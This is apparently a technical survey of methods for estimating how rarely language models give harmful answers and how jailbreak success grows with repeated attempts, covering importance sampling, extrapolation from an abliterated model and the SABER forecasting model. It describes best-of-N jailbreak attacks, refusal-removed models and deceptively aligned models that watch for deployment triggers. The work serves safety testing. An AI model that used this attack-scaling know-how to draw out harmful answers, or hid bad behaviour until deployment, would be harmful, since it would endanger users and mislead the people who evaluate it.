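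The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which doesn't require the model to produce the target token. It records the model's activations on ordinary random inputs, fits a distribution to them and calculates how often that distribution would yield the target. The simpler version assumes that the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit follows a bell curve. The more elaborate version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from each input with the second part from every input. This turns 65,000 real vectors into about 4 billion artificial ones, but it is valid only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

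Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, and the bell curve was barely better than guessing a constant. But this ranking depends on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, the penalty was

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

The penalty is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate, 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Because several methods often returned zero, Wu and Hilton first passed all the estimates through a fitted curve that could turn zeros into small positive numbers. They fitted the curve to the true probabilities, which a real tester would not have.

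Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the benchmark with a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero, so it needs no such curve. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the target, so its estimate was zero, while QLD's estimates were too high.

They also added a method that splits a rare event into a sequence of more common ones. Suppose 10% of activation vectors come within a certain distance of producing the target, 10% of those come closer still, and so on for six levels. The probability is then $0.1^6$, or one in a million, even though each step has a probability of one in ten. The method uses a distribution fitted to the activations, so a poor fit makes the estimate wrong.

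When the penalties for overestimates and underestimates were about equal, splitting did better than QLD and both importance-sampling methods on the one-layer and four-layer models, and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the penalty for underestimates was much larger, QLD did better than splitting because it erred on the high side. A developer who would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a danger might reasonably prefer QLD.

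### Estimating without an example

Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which favours activation extrapolation even though that method performed worse in their comparison. Importance sampling returns zero unless it finds at least one instance of the behaviour, and some instances may be practically impossible to find. ARC's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that converts any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the output as random gives an easy estimate of the probability of that output, one in $2^{256}$.

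A dangerous model could have a trigger that is just as hard to find. ARC is particularly concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and looks for clues that it has been deployed. A search for bad inputs might never find the right clue, but an estimate based on the model's internal workings might still reveal a risk.

ARC also wants to train models to have a lower estimated probability of bad behaviour. With importance sampling, this would mean finding inputs that cause bad behaviour and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. An estimate that needs no such examples would give developers a new way to train against bad behaviour.

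So far this is mostly a hope. As Wu and Hilton acknowledge, a developer could easily filter out a single unwanted token, and the behaviours people worry about take many tokens. Neither their results nor Parulekar and Liu's cover a full sampled answer.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri also extrapolate, but they work with full sampled answers. Their method, described in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), is called Logit Path Extrapolation and needs a less safe version of the model under test. At every token, it runs both models on the text so far and blends their logits:

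$$u_\alpha = \alpha\,u_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{less safe}}.$$

The blend is the original model at $\alpha = 1$ and the less safe one at $\alpha = 0$. The tester measures how often the blend complies with a harmful request at values of $\alpha$ where compliance is common, then plots the logarithm of that rate against $\alpha$. Pernice and Aranguri found that the points lie roughly on a straight line when the rate is below about 50%. Extending the line to $\alpha = 1$ gives an estimate of the original model's compliance rate.

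For example, suppose the blend complies 10% of the time at $\alpha = 0.6$, 2% at 0.7 and 0.4% at 0.8. Each step of 0.1 divides the rate by five. Extrapolating two more steps gives 0.08% at 0.9 and 0.016% at 1.0, or about one in 6,000. Measuring that last rate to within 10% by direct sampling would take about 600,000 samples.

A simple case suggests why the line might be straight. If the first token determines whether the model refuses or complies, blending the logits makes the log odds of compliance, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, exactly linear in $\alpha$. When $p$ is small, the log odds are almost equal to $\ln p$, so $\ln p$ is nearly linear too. Real answers involve many tokens, however, and Pernice and Aranguri present the line as an empirical pattern that may not hold in other settings.

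The line could fail, as a proposal model can, by missing one kind of harmful answer. Suppose that both models in the example also give a second kind of harmful answer 0.05% of the time, whatever the blend. The measured rates become 10.05%, 2.05% and 0.45%, and the fitted line predicts about 0.02% for the original model. The true rate is 0.066%, more than three times the prediction. The second kind adds little to the rates that take few samples to measure, but it accounts for most of the harmful answers at $\alpha = 1$.

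Random error also grows the further the line is extended. Pernice and Aranguri use between 13 and 100 samples per blend for the fit. If 100 samples at each of two blends gave 10 compliant answers at 0.6 and two at 0.7, the line would predict a compliance rate of 0.016%. With one compliant answer at 0.7, it would predict 0.001%, and with three, 0.08%. They measure in steps of 0.05, which gives them more points and a steadier line, but the estimate could still be wrong by a large factor.

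They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model. The less safe version was an "abliterated" copy, from which someone had removed the internal direction associated with refusal. From 200 HarmBench prompts, they kept those the original model never complied with in 100 samples, then split these by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. Using up to 30 times fewer samples, the method told the two groups apart as well as brute force did.

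The score was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt from the group with some compliance gets a higher estimate than one from the group with none. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so multiplying them all by 100 would leave it unchanged. The test is therefore good evidence that the method can pick out prompts worth sampling more, but it provides little evidence about whether the estimated probabilities are accurate.

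The groups also depend on the judge, GPT-5.4-mini with a refusal rubric from StrongREJECT. If the judge wrongly flagged one answer in 100,000, about 63% of the prompts with no real compliance would end up in the wrong group.

Logit Path Extrapolation also beat importance sampling, but the comparison may have been unfair to importance sampling. Pernice and Aranguri used the abliterated model itself as the proposal and don't describe any of the tuning that Angell and colleagues used to keep the importance weights even. An untuned proposal would probably do badly with full-length answers.

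### Tilting the distribution towards a rare property

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, a paper from the ICML conference, adapt a technique from statistical physics. It needs a graded score $\phi(x)$ for each text $x$, which it uses to tilt the model's distribution $p$:

$$p_\lambda(x) = \frac{e^{-\lambda\phi(x)}\,p(x)}{Z(\lambda)}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is the model's own distribution. Negative values of $\lambda$ make high-scoring texts more likely, while texts with equal scores keep their relative probabilities. The constant $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, but calculating it exactly would require summing over every possible text.

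Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids that sum by changing one text repeatedly. The procedure cuts the current text at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. If all texts have the same length, it accepts the new version with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{-\lambda(\phi_{\text{new}}-\phi_{\text{old}})}\right)$$

and otherwise keeps the old one. At $\lambda = -1$, it always accepts an ending that raises the score and accepts one that lowers it by 2 about 14% of the time. After enough steps, the texts it visits follow the tilted distribution. A statistical procedure then combines the results from several values of $\lambda$ and reweights them to match the original model.

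The acceptance rule uses neither $Z$ nor the model's token probabilities, so an outside tester could use the method through a commercial service that lets customers supply the start of an answer for the model to continue.

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, by estimating how often its text would be hard to read. They scored the text with the automated readability index, which rises with the length of words and sentences. They compared the method with 4.2 million ordinary samples, which took a similar number of generated tokens. Ordinary sampling produced few or no examples at the extremes, while the tilted chains produced many and gave estimates orders of magnitude smaller. The least readable texts were often highly repetitive, such as a story about a character whose name repeated the syllable "ru"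 dozens of times.

There is no independent reference for those extreme estimates. Dorman and colleagues found that doubling the length of the chains changed some of them by almost their entire value, so they consider those results probably right to within an order of magnitude.

Applying the method to harmful answers would also require a suitable score. A yes-or-no judge gives almost every text 0, so its scores can't guide the chain toward refusals that are closer to compliance. The StrongREJECT formula has the same problem despite its graded scores, because it gives every refusal 0. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a smoother measure that correlates with the behaviour of interest, but they have not tested one for harm.

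### Copying promising unfinished answers

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model but stops some answers before they finish. Suppose a tester starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 1%. After a few tokens, 98 look like refusals and two look like compliance. The method gives each group 50 places, so it drops some of the refusals and copies the two compliant openings. Each group keeps its total weight, so each refusal now has a weight of 1.96% and each compliant opening has a weight of 0.04%. The model then continues all 100 independently. If five of the compliant openings lead to harmful answers and no refusal does, the estimate is $5 \times 0.04\%$, or 0.2%.

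The actual method regroups the answers several times. Its estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped, but poor grouping can make it less accurate than brute force. The best versions group answers by the model's internal activations early on, because the harm score of a few opening tokens is not very informative.

Liu and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, averaging five runs of 1,024 samples each. The next table compares their errors with the expected error of brute-force sampling, calculated from the reference rates and the same total of 5,120 samples.

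| StrongREJECT category | Reference rate | Weighted ensemble error | Importance sampling error | Typical brute-force error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 13.9% | 30.9% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 15.8% | 43.8% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 25.6% | 128.8% | 28% |

The weighted ensemble beat importance sampling in all three categories but had no clear advantage over brute force, because harmful answers were too common for the ensemble to help much. The comparison is poor evidence against properly tuned importance sampling, because the baseline's proposal distribution gave harmful answers 2.34% of the time for disinformation and 1.88% for hate, less often than the original model did.

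A test on toxic children's stories involved a much rarer event, with a reference rate of about one in 80,000. The best versions of the weighted ensemble needed about half as many samples as brute force, but a version that grouped answers only by toxicity score needed more than twice as many.

A tester who revises the judge's definition of harm could reuse the method's samples. In another test on toxic stories, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling and re-estimated the rate from the same samples. At the lowest threshold, the versions that grouped by activations were within about 2% of the reference, while importance sampling was 58% too low because its proposal had been built for the narrower definition.

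### Checking estimates against known probabilities

A reference made by brute force is too noisy to verify very small estimates. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, got around this by choosing events with probabilities they could calculate accurately, such as the appearance of a particular token anywhere in an output. For each ordinary output $y$ of length $L$, they added up the probability that the model gave to the target token $v$ at every step until it appeared:

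$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p(v \mid y_{<\ell})\,\mathbf{1}[v \notin y_{<\ell}].$$

The average of this sum over many outputs equals the probability that the token appears. Every output contributes to the estimate, even if it doesn't contain the token. Brute-force sampling would need about 100 billion outputs to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to within 10%.

Iterative Unalignment is a form of importance sampling that creates its proposal distribution by adjusting the model's weights. Training increases a smooth stand-in for the event, here the average log probability of the target token, so the method doesn't need an example of the event to start from. On events with probabilities from one in 10 million to one in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as brute-force sampling, even counting training.

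Even so, individual estimates varied a lot. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16, for events with probabilities below one in 10 million. Yang and colleagues also report that Dorman and colleagues' method produced no hits on events rarer than about one in 100,000. They attribute this to the method's small edits, which make isolated groups of texts hard to reach.

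These results are strong evidence for a narrow kind of event, in which the tester knows which token to make more likely. A harmful answer can take many forms, and if the stand-in favoured only some of them, the proposal could miss the others.

### Finding a harmful answer without estimating its rate

Two other methods can help find harmful answers but do not estimate query risk. Diverse response sampling, from March 2026, looks for answers that differ from one another, so that a small batch covers more possibilities. A method presented at the MLSys 2026 conference searches possible outputs systematically instead of drawing them at random.

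When a sampler chooses answers for their variety, the proportion that are harmful does not reflect the model's probabilities. Five of ten answers could be harmful even if the model's query risk is 0.01%. Correcting for this would require knowing how likely the sampler was to choose each answer.

Finding one harmful text also proves little by itself, because without truncation the model gives every text some probability, including harmful ones. The text's probability is a lower bound on query risk, but for most long answers it is too small to be useful. A search can raise the bound by adding the probabilities of all the different harmful answers it finds. An upper bound would require accounting for nearly all the model's possible answers, which is impractical for long outputs.

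Found answers can still improve an estimate, because a tester can calculate their weights to check whether an importance-sampling proposal covers them.

### Comparing the methods

The choice of method depends first on access to the model. A tester who sees only finished answers is limited to brute force, while a developer could use any of the methods below. The methods also estimate different things. Those for single tokens estimate a probability over random inputs, while the others concern answers to a fixed question.

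| Method | Access needed | Output | Main assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Sampled answers | Rate | There are enough samples to observe the event | Serves as the reference for most other methods |
| Importance sampling, Angell and colleagues | Activations and token probabilities | Rate | The proposal covers the main kinds of harmful answer | Good at about 1 in 1,000 and above |
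| Iterative Unalignment, Yang and colleagues | Model weights | Rate | The stand-in covers the whole event | Verified for chosen tokens down to 1 in a billion |
| Weighted ensemble, Liu and colleagues | Ability to continue partial answers; activations for the best versions | Rate | The groups separate promising openings from the rest | Modest savings at about 1 in 80,000 |
| Logit Path Extrapolation, Pernice and Aranguri | Logits of the model and a less safe version | Extrapolated rate | The log rate follows a straight line | Ranked prompts well for one 4B model |
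| Tilted sampling, Dorman and colleagues | Ability to continue partial answers | Distribution of a graded score | The chain reaches all the important kinds of text | Readability of an 8M model, with no reference at the extremes |
| Importance sampling over inputs, Wu and Hilton | Gradients | Rate of one token over random inputs | The search finds inputs that trigger the token | Often returned zero for the rarest tokens |
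| Activation extrapolation (QLD), Wu and Hilton | Activations | Rate of one token over random inputs | Two parts of the activations are independent | Overestimated the rarest tokens |
| Activation splitting, Parulekar and Liu | Activations | Rate of one token over random inputs | The fitted distribution matches real activations | Less biased than QLD, but with more scattered errors |
| Diverse response sampling | Control over how answers are drawn | Examples | Varied answers include the harmful kinds | Gives no rate to check |
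| Systematic output search | Token probabilities, if it is to give a bound | Examples, and possibly a lower bound | The search reaches harmful answers | Gives no full rate to check |

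## How the chance of a harmful answer grows with repeated attempts

Anyone who wants a harmful answer can ask more than once. The usual measure is therefore ASR@N, the share of questions for which at least one of $N$ attempts yields a harmful answer. Researchers working on mathematics and programming call the same measure pass@k. For one question with a known risk, the at-least-one formula gives the chance of a harmful answer directly. For a set of questions with different risks, ASR@N grows much more slowly than that formula predicts, because the riskiest questions yield harmful answers early and the safest ones remain.

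A tester who can run only 100 attempts per question but wants to predict the result of 1,000 has to make an assumption about how risk varies between questions, and the prediction depends heavily on that assumption.

### Why unequal risk slows the growth

Let $\theta$ be the probability that one attempt at a question succeeds. The question stays unbroken, meaning that it has yielded no harmful answer, with probability $(1-\theta)^N$. This falls exponentially, since each attempt multiplies it by the same factor. The share of a whole set that stays unbroken is the average of these probabilities:

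$$1 - \mathrm{ASR@}N = \mathbb{E}[(1-\theta)^N].$$

Suppose half the questions have a 20% risk of a harmful answer on each attempt and the other half have a 0.1% risk. After 100 attempts, practically every question in the first half has produced a harmful answer, but about 90% of those in the second half have not, so ASR@100 is about 55%. If every question had the average risk of about 10%, ASR@100 would be over 99.99%.

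Using the average risk can overstate the chance of a harmful answer over repeated attempts, but never understate it. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a study of reasoning problems, uses Jensen's inequality to show that putting the average success probability into the formula can overstate success over repeated attempts.

*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, ran each combination of task, model and supporting software four times. The attack success rate was 46.0% with one run and 55.0% with four. If every combination had a 46% risk on each run, the rate with four runs would have been about 91%.

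Researchers had earlier noticed that the unbroken share often follows a power law, so every tenfold increase in attempts divides it by about the same number. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how this fits with exponential decline on each question. In existing data on mathematics problems and on attacks against 159 HarmBench questions, each question's curve fell exponentially, as the formula predicts, but the average over questions usually followed a power law.

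A power law with exponent $b$ provably appears only if the density of risks $\theta$ near zero is proportional to $\theta^{b-1}$. This requires enough very safe questions, spread over enough levels of risk, that some remain unbroken after any number of attempts. Llama 3 8B was an exception. The attack succeeded on every question within the sampling budget, so the model had no such supply of very safe questions, and the share left unbroken fell faster than any power law.

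### The SABER model

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a forecasting method called SABER on the same idea in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. In each attempt, the attack produces a new version of the prompt, the model generates a new answer, and the judge gives a verdict. The risk $\theta$ is therefore the question's query risk averaged over the versions of the prompt that the attack produces.

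SABER assumes that these risks follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with the density

$$f(\theta) = \frac{\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

The constant $B(\alpha,\beta)$ makes the total probability 1. Lowering $\alpha$ puts more questions near zero risk, and lowering $\beta$ puts more near a risk of 1. The average risk is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$.

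The Beta distribution makes the average easy to calculate. Multiplying the density by $(1-\theta)^N$ only raises the exponent of $(1-\theta)$ by $N$, so the integral is another Beta function:

$$1 - \mathrm{ASR@}N = \int_0^1 (1-\theta)^N f(\theta)\,d\theta = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} = \prod_{i=0}^{N-1}\frac{\beta+i}{\alpha+\beta+i}.$$

The last form, which also appears in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), describes the process one attempt at a time. If the first $i$ attempts at a question have all failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta+i)$.

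Feng and colleagues tested their fitting procedure on simulated data with $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$. With these values, the first attempt succeeds on 9.1% of questions. Among questions still unbroken after 100 attempts, the next attempt succeeds only 0.38% of the time, and after 1,000 attempts only 0.04% of the time. The rate falls because the questions still unbroken were safer from the start, not because any question became safer.

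For large $N$ the product is close to a power law:

$$1 - \mathrm{ASR@}N \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. With $\alpha = 0.4$, every tenfold increase in attempts leaves about 40% of the unbroken questions still unbroken.

| Attempts per question | ASR@N with $\alpha = 0.4$, $\beta = 4$ | ASR@N if every question had the average risk |
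|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | practically 100% |

The two columns start from the same success rate. In the first, about 30% of questions have a risk below 1%, and about 12% have one below 0.1%. These low-risk questions account for nearly all the difference between the columns after 100 attempts.

### Why observed rates give forecasts that are too low

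If a tester has made $n$ attempts at each question, ASR@N needs no model for any $N$ up to $n$. For a question with $c$ successes, the tester can calculate the chance that $N$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ include at least one success:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{N}\bigg/\binom{n}{N}.$$

The average of this over questions is an unbiased estimate of ASR@N. With $N$ above $n$, there aren't enough attempts to pick from.

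A simple alternative is to take each question's observed success rate, $\hat\theta_i = c_i/n$, as its true risk and use the at-least-one formula:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[1-(1-\hat\theta_i)^N\right],$$

where $K$ is the number of questions. The trouble is that a question with no success in 100 attempts gets an estimated risk of zero, so the formula predicts that it will never break. Its true risk could be 0.3%, in which case 1,000 attempts would break it about 95% of the time.

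In the example with $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$, about 26% of questions produce no harmful answer in the first 100 attempts, and 60% of those would produce one by the thousandth. The simple formula predicts that none of them will. It also predicts that a question with even one harmful answer in 100 attempts will almost certainly produce one within 1,000, since $0.99^{1{,}000}$ is about 0.00004. It therefore predicts that about 74% of questions will produce a harmful answer within 1,000 attempts, practically the same as the rate observed at 100, but the true figure is 89%.

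### Fitting the distribution and extending it

SABER estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the number of successes on each question. Under the model, the probability of $c$ successes in $n$ attempts is

$$P(c) = \binom{n}{c}\frac{B(c+\alpha,\; n-c+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

This is the Beta-binomial distribution. A computer searches for the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts for all the questions most probable. Under this fit, zero successes in 100 attempts is evidence that a risk is probably low, not proof that it is zero. The number of attempts can also differ between questions.

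In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) proposed the same fit a few months before SABER. They argued against the common practice of fitting a straight line to the success rates on logarithmic axes. The points all come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and the line can predict success rates above 100%.

They also pointed out that extrapolating from an early trend can give the wrong result. Suppose the share of prompts that have not produced a harmful answer after $N$ attempts is $0.9/N + 0.05/N^{0.1}$. The first term is much larger for the first few attempts, so the share at first seems to fall about tenfold for every tenfold increase in $N$. By 1,000 attempts, the second term accounts for nearly all of the share, and another tenfold increase in $N$ reduces it by only about a fifth.

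Kazdan and colleagues gave extra attempts to the questions with the fewest successes, because those questions determine the results at large $N$. In tests on mathematics, programming and harmful requests, their forecasts were closer than those of earlier methods to reference results from 10,000 attempts per question.

Feng and colleagues' preferred version of SABER starts from the success rate observed at $n$ attempts and uses the fitted $\alpha$ only to extend it:

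$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR@}N} = 1 - (1 - \mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

This method is called the anchored estimator. If 74% of questions break within 100 attempts and $\hat\alpha$ is 0.4, the predicted share still unbroken after 1,000 attempts is $0.26 \times 0.1^{0.4}$, or about 10%, so about 90% are predicted to break. Starting from the measured share at 100 attempts keeps the forecast tied to real data even if the Beta distribution fits imperfectly, and it removes $\beta$ from the formula.

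The forecast becomes more sensitive to $\hat\alpha$ the further it extends. If $\hat\alpha$ were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the unbroken share would be about 13% at 1,000 attempts and 1.6% at a million. If it were 0.5, the share would be about 8% at 1,000 attempts and 0.26% at a million, where the two forecasts differ by a factor of six. Feng and colleagues derive a confidence interval for $\alpha$, but it accounts only for sampling error, not the possibility that the risks don't follow a Beta distribution.

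### How well SABER predicted 1,000 attempts

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 text questions from HarmBench, using all 12 combinations of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per question at temperature 1 to establish the reference rates. They then predicted ASR@1000 from 100 of those attempts, drawn at random, and repeated this five times.

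The average error was 1.66 percentage points for the anchored estimator and 12.04 for the formula that uses observed rates. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the individual results. The table shows five of the 12 combinations.

| Attack | Model | Judge | Measured ASR@1000 | Forecast from observed rates | SABER forecast |
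|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Text augmentation | GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Text augmentation | GPT-4.1-mini | Prompted GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Text augmentation | Llama-3.1-8B | Prompted GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |
| ADV-LLM | Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third row shows SABER's worst result, an error of 6 points. Smaller budgets also worked fairly well. With 50 attempts per question, the average error at 1,000 attempts was 2.3 points. With 100 attempts per question but only 40 of the 159 questions, it was 2.9 points.

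The 86% reduction in error is less impressive than it sounds because the baseline is weak. With 100 attempts, the formula that uses observed rates predicts almost no further growth in success, so almost any sensible extrapolation would beat it. The comparison also omits Kazdan and colleagues' method. Still, an average error below 2 points is good for forecasts that extend the data tenfold.

SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two, so a developer who relies on it in a safety test will more often underestimate the risk. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency and leave the explanation to future work.

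In some cases, the choice of judge mattered more than SABER's error. For text augmentation against Llama-3.1-8B, the measured ASR@1000 was 97.6% with HarmBench's judge and 88.0% with a prompted GPT-4.1-mini. Answers the judge wrongly flags as harmful also accumulate over 1,000 attempts. SABER would predict them along with the real successes, so its accuracy doesn't measure how many answers were harmful.

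### Rankings that reverse

With one attempt per question, ADV-LLM succeeded more often than text augmentation against GPT-4.1-mini, according to HarmBench's judge. By 15 attempts, text augmentation had the higher success rate, and at 1,000 attempts its rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

The fitted distributions explain the reversal. ADV-LLM had $\alpha = 0.16$ and $\beta = 0.44$, so it nearly always worked on some questions and almost never on others, with an average success rate of about 27% per attempt. Text augmentation had $\alpha = 0.37$ and $\beta = 2.14$. Its average was only about 15%, but it had fewer questions with almost no chance of success, so further attempts helped it more.

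The ranking of models can also change with the number of samples. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues found in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025; ICLR 2026) that some models looked more robust than others with one sample per question but less robust with 50.

Attack success rates should be compared at the same number of attempts, because the ranking may change with that number. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the example of an attack that works on 1% of attempts. Over 90 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 60%, though the attack itself has not improved. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that testers choose several numbers of attempts in advance and report the results for all of them, so that they can't pick the most favorable one afterwards.

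### Small alpha means slow growth

The anchored formula can also estimate how many attempts it takes to reach a target success rate $\tau$:

$$\hat N_\tau = n\left(\frac{1-\mathrm{ASR@}n}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\hat\alpha}.$$

Feng and colleagues tried this with a target of 95% and 200 attempts per question. The formula predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts for three combinations, and the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

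The formula implies that risk grows slowly with $N$ when $\alpha$ is small, so reaching a high target takes many attempts. Just after the formula, however, the paper says that a small $\alpha$ means risk grows rapidly and that a modest budget may be enough to reach a high target. Suppose 80% of questions break within 100 attempts and the target is 95%. The unbroken share must then fall by a factor of four, from 20% to 5%. This takes about 570 attempts in total with $\alpha = 0.8$, but about 102,000 with $\alpha = 0.2$.

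The reported results agree with the formula. ADV-LLM against GPT-4.1-mini had the smallest fitted values of $\alpha$, about 0.15, and the lowest success rates at 1,000 attempts, 72% to 75%. The largest value, 1.44, corresponded to a success rate of 100%. The mistake is only in the verbal explanation and doesn't affect the forecasts, but a reader who relied on that explanation would rank the risks in reverse order.

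### Questions that never break

A Beta distribution gives every question some risk above zero, so SABER's predicted success rate approaches 100% as $N$ grows. But some questions may have no risk, for example because a filter blocks every harmful answer. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share $\pi$ of questions has zero risk, so the predicted rate levels off at $1-\pi$.

It is hard to tell from a small sample whether such questions exist. The next table compares the earlier example with a second set, in which 20% of questions have zero risk and the risks of the other 80% follow a Beta distribution with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 9$.

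| Attempts per question | Every question has some risk | 20% of questions have no risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 8% |
| 10 | 41% | 42% |
| 100 | 74% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 79% |
| 1 million | 99% | 80% |

The success rates are nearly equal up to 100 attempts, then diverge. A tester with 100 attempts per question would have to look for subtler differences, such as how many questions have exactly one success. Among 159 questions, that would be about 16 in the first set and 10 in the second, a difference that chance variation could easily hide.

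Feng and colleagues tested how well the Beta distribution fitted their data. Nine of the 12 combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed. They attribute the poor fits partly to an excess of questions with observed rates near 0 or 1. Passing the test doesn't confirm the distribution's shape near zero, though, because questions with risks of one in 10,000 and one in a million would both usually show no successes in 100 attempts.

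### What a fixed number of attempts can determine

The difficulty extends beyond zero-risk questions. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) treats the questions as random draws from a larger pool and proves that $n$ attempts per question generally don't determine ASR@N for any $N$ above $n$, however many questions the tester adds. The counts determine only the first $n$ moments of the risk distribution (the averages of $\theta, \theta^2, \dots, \theta^n$), and distributions with the same first $n$ moments can still have different ASR@N at larger $N$.

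The share of questions that will break can also be bounded without assuming how risks are distributed. If a share $u$ of questions is unbroken after $n$ attempts, the share still unbroken after a larger number $N$ lies between $u^{N/n}$ and $u$. With 26% unbroken at 100 attempts, ASR@1000 could be anywhere from 74% to over 99.999%. It is at the low end if each question breaks either always or never, and at the high end if all questions have equal risk. The formula that uses observed rates gives practically the low end, and the one that uses the average risk gives something near the high end. SABER's 90% lies between the two ends because of its Beta assumption.

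The full set of counts can narrow the range. Singh and Singh used public data on Llama-3-8B's 10,000 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems. They calculated what a tester could conclude from fewer attempts per problem, with an unlimited number of problems. With 16 attempts per problem, the share of problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from 0.09% to 17%. With 64, the range was 6.6% to 6.8%.

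They then compared Beta-binomial forecasts of the unsolved share with the data. The forecasts were somewhat too high for two sets of MATH results and one of programming problems, and most of SABER's errors were in the same direction. For GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test, the forecast was at least 85 times too low. Llama-3-70B solved all but one of the 127 problems more than 20% of the time, but solved the other in only 13 of 10,000 attempts. A Beta curve fitted to the whole set gave almost no weight to such an isolated case.

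These were not safety tests, but a set of harmful questions could have the same pattern if the model refuses one topic far more firmly than the rest. SABER would then overestimate the chance of a harmful answer.

The Beta assumption also affects how a tester should divide a limited number of attempts among questions. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ most precisely with about 1,000 questions and 10 attempts at each. This split is a good choice if the risks follow a Beta distribution. A tester who isn't sure they do will learn more from extra attempts per question, because adding questions with only 10 attempts each can't show what happens beyond the tenth attempt.

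### Whether the power law continues

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that attack success follows a power law with a fixed exponent. In a run of 10,000 attempts per question, the exponent measured around each number of attempts rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

Some of this drift is compatible with SABER. The local exponent of a Beta model is roughly $\alpha N/(\alpha+\beta+N)$, which starts low and rises with $N$ but can't exceed $\alpha$. If the measured exponent kept rising past that limit, SABER would underestimate success at large $N$. This may be one reason its forecasts tend to be too low, though Feng and colleagues did not test that explanation.

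*Escaping Alignment* attributes the late, faster decline to the limited number of questions. Once only the few safest questions are left, the share still unbroken falls exponentially at a rate set by their risks, because no safer questions remain to slow the decline. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more general model in which the safest cases determine how success grows. For instance, if every question has at least a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer per attempt, at most 37% can remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts and at most 0.005% after 10,000.

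The fitted $\alpha$ therefore describes one combination of question set, attack, model and judge, and Feng and colleagues say it may change if any of these changes. Predicting the riskiest question among many new ones requires a different method, and SABER's tests provide no evidence about that problem.

Their evidence also stops at 1,000 attempts. Kazdan and colleagues used 10,000 reference attempts per question, and they note that they could not measure risks below about one in 10,000 and that large developers need forecasts for far more attempts.

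### Attempts that are not independent

SABER, like the at-least-one formula, assumes that attempts are independent and carry the same risk. An attack that learns from earlier refusals could succeed in fewer attempts than predicted, and Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from their method. A service that blocks suspicious users could keep the chance of a harmful answer from growing further.
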